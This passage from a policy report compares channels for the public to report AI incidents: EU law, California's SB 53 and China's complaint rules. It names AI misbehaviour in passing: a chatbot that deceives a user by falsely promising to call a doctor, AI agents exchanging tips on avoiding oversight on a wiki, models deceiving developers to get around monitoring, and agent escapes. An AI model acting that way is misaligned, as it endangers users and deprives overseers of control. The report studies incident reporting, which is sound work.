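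**The Digital Services Act.** ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The designation covers only the retrieval of information. If ChatGPT had searched the web and presented a dangerous medical site as reliable, a complaint under this law would be plausible. A promise to call a doctor involves no search, so it probably falls outside the designation.

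Where the law applies, it gives complainants stronger rights than Article 85 does. Both sides have a right to be heard and to learn the status of the complaint, under national law. OpenAI will also have to assess whether its search function creates systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. These extra duties begin four months after the company receives notice of the designation, around the end of 2026, and only the Commission can enforce them.

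Trusted flaggers would not help the user. These are expert organisations, and online platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. The rule does not cover search engines, so it does not apply to ChatGPT. It does apply to Reddit, which the EU designated as a very large platform on the same day, according to New Vision's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Even on a platform, a false promise of help is not necessarily illegal content.

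**Product safety and liability.** The General Product Safety Regulation has the most suitable threshold for a worried user, because consumers can report a product that might be dangerous before anyone is hurt and without alleging a breach of law. Authorities must follow up complaints as appropriate and tell complainants about the follow-up in accordance with national law. Manufacturers must report accidents that their products cause.

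It is unclear whether an online chatbot counts as a "product" under the regulation. The regulation defines a product as an "item", which fits a talking toy much better than a website. The AI Act's recitals describe the regulation as a safety net for AI systems related to products, which would clearly cover the toy but perhaps not ChatGPT. An official who normally handles faulty appliances might reasonably doubt that a chatbot case is within their remit.

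A new EU directive on product liability provides a separate route to compensation. It expressly treats software as a product and covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which would help a user who cannot see why ChatGPT made its promise. But the directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the conversation took place on 1 December, the user would have to rely on older rules, which are less clear about whether software counts as a product.

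**Consumer groups.** The AI Act is on the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions. If ChatGPT had deceived many people in the same way, a Dutch consumer organisation could ask a court to stop the practice and award compensation. The user could not start this kind of case alone and would probably have to wait years for the result.

This route may have an advantage because the list covers the whole AI Act, including Articles 53 to 55, which the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes. A consumer organisation could therefore argue in court that OpenAI had breached Article 55 by assessing its model's risks badly. The organisation would have to show that the breach harmed or could harm consumers' collective interests. OpenAI could reply that the duty protects society from large-scale risks and gives individual consumers no claim. No court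 appears to have ruled on this question.

### What none of the routes covers

Now suppose the user had become suspicious after ten minutes, called an ambulance and recovered without lasting harm. They want someone to check whether the model generates the same promise for other people and to tell them the result, but they do not want money.

A product liability claim would fail without damage, and a consumer organisation would need many similar cases, which the user has no way to find. A data protection authority would have to answer, but only about the user's data. A product safety authority might decline because it does not regard ChatGPT as a product.

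The AI Office could examine both ChatGPT and its model, but it would not have to do so or tell the user what it found. If the same promise had come from another company's health app built on OpenAI's model, the user's complaint about the app would go to a national authority instead. The user would have no right to complain to the AI Office about the model, even if every app built on it had the same flaw.

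## Laws and proposals for a channel open to everyone

In California, the user whose chatbot invented a doctor could report the underlying model on a state form. In China, the company would have to accept the user's complaint and tell them the outcome. The AI Act provides for neither, but the EU could create a channel for reports about models in several ways, and part of the work could be done without changing the law.

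### Seven choices

Wei and Heim say that anyone designing a system for reporting AI incidents has to make seven choices. The last column shows how they apply to the AI Office's public complaints tool.

| Choice | Options | The public complaints tool today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible for it | Holding providers responsible |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, company staff, companies and authorities can send or receive reports | Anyone, to the AI Office |
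| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Any, if it suggests an infringement |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Any stage, if it suggests an infringement |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Between open and confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, publication, audit or regulatory action | Possible investigation and fine |

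Risk develops in stages. For example, a model's tendency to invent doctors is a hazard. It becomes a situation when a company puts the model into an app for people with heart disease. If a user believes the model's promise of a doctor and delays getting care but recovers at home, that is a near miss. If the delay injures them, it is harm.

The type of incident matters because different specialists handle each type. For example, safety specialists protect people from an AI system, while security specialists protect the system from attackers. Most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim reviewed do not accept reports of both safety and rights incidents. The AI Act covers both in one definition, so the same office may have to judge a heart patient's injury and a case of discrimination.

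### Learning or punishment

Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Reporting systems that aim at both learning and punishment are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. An authority that wants to learn promises confidentiality and no penalties so that people will admit small mistakes early, whereas one that wants to punish needs evidence it can present to the company, and often a witness.

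Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for AI. One could be voluntary and meant for learning, like the system in aviation, and another could let regulators audit companies after reports from citizens.

Some evidence supports giving the public's reports to a regulator. Wei and Heim cite research in which such reports improved product safety, and they expect the effect to be stronger when the regulator can act against the company. In a separate study of American data breach laws, requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

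Regulators also have a reason not to invite reports, since receiving many can make them look bad. The AI Office would be in an awkward position if it had received 500 warnings about a model and investigated none. A body without enforcement powers has less to fear from receiving many reports.

### California's open form

SB 53, a California law of 2025 on the most powerful AI models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to provide a way for "a member of the public to report a critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out the four things a report must include:

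- the date of the incident;
- the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The reporter does not have to allege that anyone broke the law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where the public can submit these reports confidentially.

Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review reports submitted by members of the public". Its annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it would omit any public report that the office had not reviewed.

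The larger problem is the definition. A critical safety incident must be one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

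A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction.

In California, the Amsterdam user's two nights in hospital would probably not have qualified. The user could try to call the false promise a loss of control, but that would stretch the term. A model that deceives its developer can meet the definition even if no one is harmed, but deceiving a user is not on the list. Deceiving a developer is the only category that requires no harm, and it is the one outsiders are least able to report because they rarely see it happen.

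The DseWiki moderator would have had a slightly better argument, because the agents were exchanging tips on avoiding oversight, but would have had to explain why messages on an old wiki showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California holds that even the breach of Hugging Face fell below the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition so far. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the beginning of 2027.

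California has not yet published any figures on reports. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none as filed. Journalists may have trouble finding out more, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The exemption protects private conversations, but it would also block the kind of request through which Gizmodo obtained the complaints about ChatGPT.

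California's rules may change soon. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from California's governor, recommends expanding safety incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Cal OES could choose to read every report from the public under the present law.

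### China's complaint channels

SB 53 also requires developers, when they release a frontier model, to publish a way for people to contact them, but it does not require them to answer. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, and tell complainants the result. Users may also complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules.

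A user in Shanghai who got a false promise from a chatbot could therefore complain to the provider and expect a reply, although the provider sets its own time limit. The provider must inform the authorities when it finds illegal content. In China, illegal content includes harmful falsehoods but also political speech that would be lawful in the EU, so complaints can serve censorship as well as safety. The Measures do not require providers to publish how many complaints they receive, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the channels work.

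The EU could adopt the duty to answer without the rules on speech. This might help more people than a government form would. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission survey in which consumers had reported product problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a public authority 10%. The company would still decide what reaches the authority, so a company channel could supplement a public channel but not replace one.

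### What civil society, researchers and companies have asked for

While experts were drafting the Code of Practice, several civil society groups argued about which risks companies should have to assess. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the Code should fully cover risks to fundamental rights, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect those rights. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), objected that the draft had moved these risks, along with those of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, into a voluntary appendix. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) acknowledged some effort on serious incident reporting but wanted independent assessments of all general-purpose models by default.

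These demands affect public reporting indirectly. If the Code does not require a company to assess a certain risk, the company has less reason to investigate when a user reports it.

The July 2026 amendment expanded the AI Office's role in supervising systems but did not give the public a right to complain about models. The Advisory Forum, civil society's official route for giving advice, was delayed in the months before the amendment. On 29 April 2026, organisations and researchers complained about the Forum in a letter to the head of the AI Office, which is on the website of ECNL (2026), a centre for non-profit law. Applications had closed seven months earlier, and the Office had still not announced the members or a first meeting.

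Researchers have made more direct proposals. Longpre, Appel and their co-authors asked for a centre to coordinate flaw reports from outsiders, and the Future of Life Institute wants better protection for people who give the Commission information. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's new rules by calling for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) and adapt its strategy as it spreads.

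That example is a strong argument for a public channel. When a model runs on the attacker's own computer or on infected machines, its developer has no logs and may never learn of the attack, so the victims may be the only people able to report it.

In its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, which suggested to GovAI that existing reporting duties have serious gaps. Its seven recommendations cover what developers must report, preserve or repair and who should investigate, but none is for a channel open to outsiders. One of them, for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, would have helped the DseWiki moderator a great deal.

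AI companies' public statements have focused more on their own incident reporting, such as the disclosure framework that OpenAI promised after the wiki incident. Wei and Heim expect competition to make developers reluctant to share information voluntarily. To address this, GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

### Cost, duplication and noise

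The AI Office has a small staff, so the workload is a serious objection to a channel open to everyone. California limits the workload by not promising to read the public's reports, but a person who spends an hour documenting a dangerous answer deserves at least to have someone look at the report. The EU could instead promise to read each report briefly and let the Office decide whether to investigate further.

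Duplicate reports can be useful, although critics could also object that a new channel would repeat reports from companies and complaints to other authorities. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the aviation regulator's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that the regulator had already received from someone else.

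Reports of a chatbot incident could work in the same way. OpenAI might report that ChatGPT gave a false promise at 14:05 and that a safeguard failed, while the user could report that they were alone, in pain and three hours from treatment by the time they called for help. If staff could match the two reports, each would add information missing from the other.

Noise is the hardest objection to answer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers acting under a legal duty submitted about 90% of the reports in an American regulator's database on medical products. That share reflects who has a duty to report, so it does not show whether the public's reports are useful enough to be worth the trouble. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified new incidents most often, but patients, relatives and the hospital's risk managers also found some.

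Chatbots have no counterpart to those hospital staff, so the case for including users is stronger. Even with statistical screening, an open channel would need limits on subject matter so that complaints about prices don't hide reports of danger.

### Three designs for the EU

The European Commission could open the AI Office's tools to complaints about models. The EU could instead send reports to a neutral body that cannot punish anyone, as aviation authorities do in the United States. Or it could create a single entry point that passes each report to the right recipient, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does. The center forwards reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator, so callers do not need to know which agency is responsible.

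| Choice | AI Office tools open to complaints about models | Neutral learning channel | Single entry point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Holding providers responsible | Learning | Depends on the recipient |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone, to the AI Office | Users, researchers and company staff, to a body that cannot fine | Anyone, to one desk that forwards the report |
| Type of incident | Any that suggests a breach of the Act | Mainly safety and security | Safety, security and rights |
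| How far the risk has materialised | Any stage, if it suggests a breach | Any stage, including hazards and near misses | Any stage |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Named, but confidential where possible | Confidential, with names deleted after follow-up | The reporter chooses before the desk forwards anything |
| Action afterwards | Information requests, evaluations and fines | Alerts without names, and published lessons | A receipt, forwarding and a record of the outcome |

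The Commission could start on the first design without new legislation. The AI Office can already monitor model providers without waiting for a complaint, so the Commission could remove the exclusion of Articles 53 to 55 from its web form and treat what people send as information. Giving people a clear right to complain would require an amendment to Article 89(2), and letting them comment before the Commission drops a case would require a change to its implementing regulation.

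Existing law also allows a university or charity to run a neutral channel, as FLARE-AI's developers already do on a small scale. The operator would need a lawful basis for keeping conversations about people's health, including that of relatives who never consented. New legislation would be needed to make companies hand over logs, or to guarantee that nobody could use a report to punish the engineer who sent it. A regulation provides this guarantee in European aviation.

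A voluntary neutral channel would also depend on companies' cooperation. Wei and Heim find that independent AI incident databases lack support from industry and government. With such support, an American directory of dam incidents combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority, gives companies a reason to cooperate because those that take part gain access to information about the incident.

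The Commission could build a basic entry point under existing law, with a questionnaire that directs people to the right form and, with their consent, forwards the report. The AI Office can already pass complaints to other authorities with consent. But the entry point could not give an authority new powers or force it to reply. Common deadlines, a duty to accept forwarded reports and a rule for choosing the responsible authority would need new legislation.

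### One report of suspected mass persuasion

Suppose an NGO in Warsaw asks 200 volunteers to talk to a popular chatbot about pensions before a parliamentary election. When the volunteers change the subject, the chatbot returns to Party X's pension plan in 62 conversations and to Party Y's in four. One company makes both the chatbot and its model. Three weeks before the vote, the NGO reports the results, with a link to every conversation.

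The NGO has good evidence that the chatbot favours one party's plan, but does not know whether anyone changed their vote, or whether the cause is the chatbot's training, hidden instructions or the volunteers' questions.

#### Through the AI Office

Today the NGO could complain about the chatbot, but it would have to argue that the chatbot manipulated voters and was likely to cause significant harm. If the AI Office also accepted complaints about models, the NGO could allege that the provider had failed to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation under Article 55. The Office could then establish the cause more reliably than any other recipient, because it could ask for the hidden instructions, search for similar conversations among millions of users and test the model.

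The complaint could stall because the NGO has not seen the provider's risk assessment and must infer from the chatbot's behaviour that the assessment was poor. It could also take too long, because the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, which is all the time left before the election. Interim measures would be faster, but 200 conversations might not be enough to show an infringement at first sight.

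The Office would probably not act on a complaint from an ordinary voter that the chatbot "keeps going on about Party X". It would have little reason to treat a single vague complaint as evidence of a breach, even if a thousand other voters had noticed the same thing.

#### Through a neutral body

The neutral body could accept both the NGO's report and the voter's, because neither would have to allege a breach. Its analysts could ask the NGO for the exact questions and look for similar accounts. An engineer at the company might also tell them, in confidence, that political answers had changed after an update on 2 March. The engineer might not tell the AI Office, for fear of getting a colleague into trouble.

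If the update had caused the problem by accident, an alert might be enough, because the company would have good reason to correct the chatbot before the vote. If somebody had introduced the bias deliberately, the same alert would warn the person responsible. The neutral body could not demand the logs or order a correction, and it would have to persuade the NGO to take its evidence to the AI Office.

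The body could also publish a warning, but a mistaken one might damage Party X, so it would first need to repeat the test with volunteers who asked about both parties in the same words.

#### Through a single entry point

The entry point would help most when a report is first filed. The NGO would file one report, and the desk could send it to the AI Office, the national election authority and the company. If the chatbot had searched the web for its answers, the report could also go to the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act. If the chatbot had tailored its answers using information about the volunteers' politics, a data protection authority would also have an interest. The voter with the vague complaint would at least learn where to send it and what to add.

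The report could then stall between the recipients, because it is less clear who should handle a chatbot that favours a party than who should handle an oil spill. The election authority might decide that AI products are the AI Office's responsibility, while the data protection authority waited to hear whether the company had used personal data. Under the present rules, the AI Office would have no complaints procedure for the part of the report about the model.

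To prevent this, the desk would have to make one authority responsible for the whole report and set a deadline for its reply. The AI Office would be the natural choice, because it can demand the instructions and logs that explain the chatbot's behaviour. The NGO's report would then go to the Office, as in the first design, and the Office would still need a procedure for handling it.
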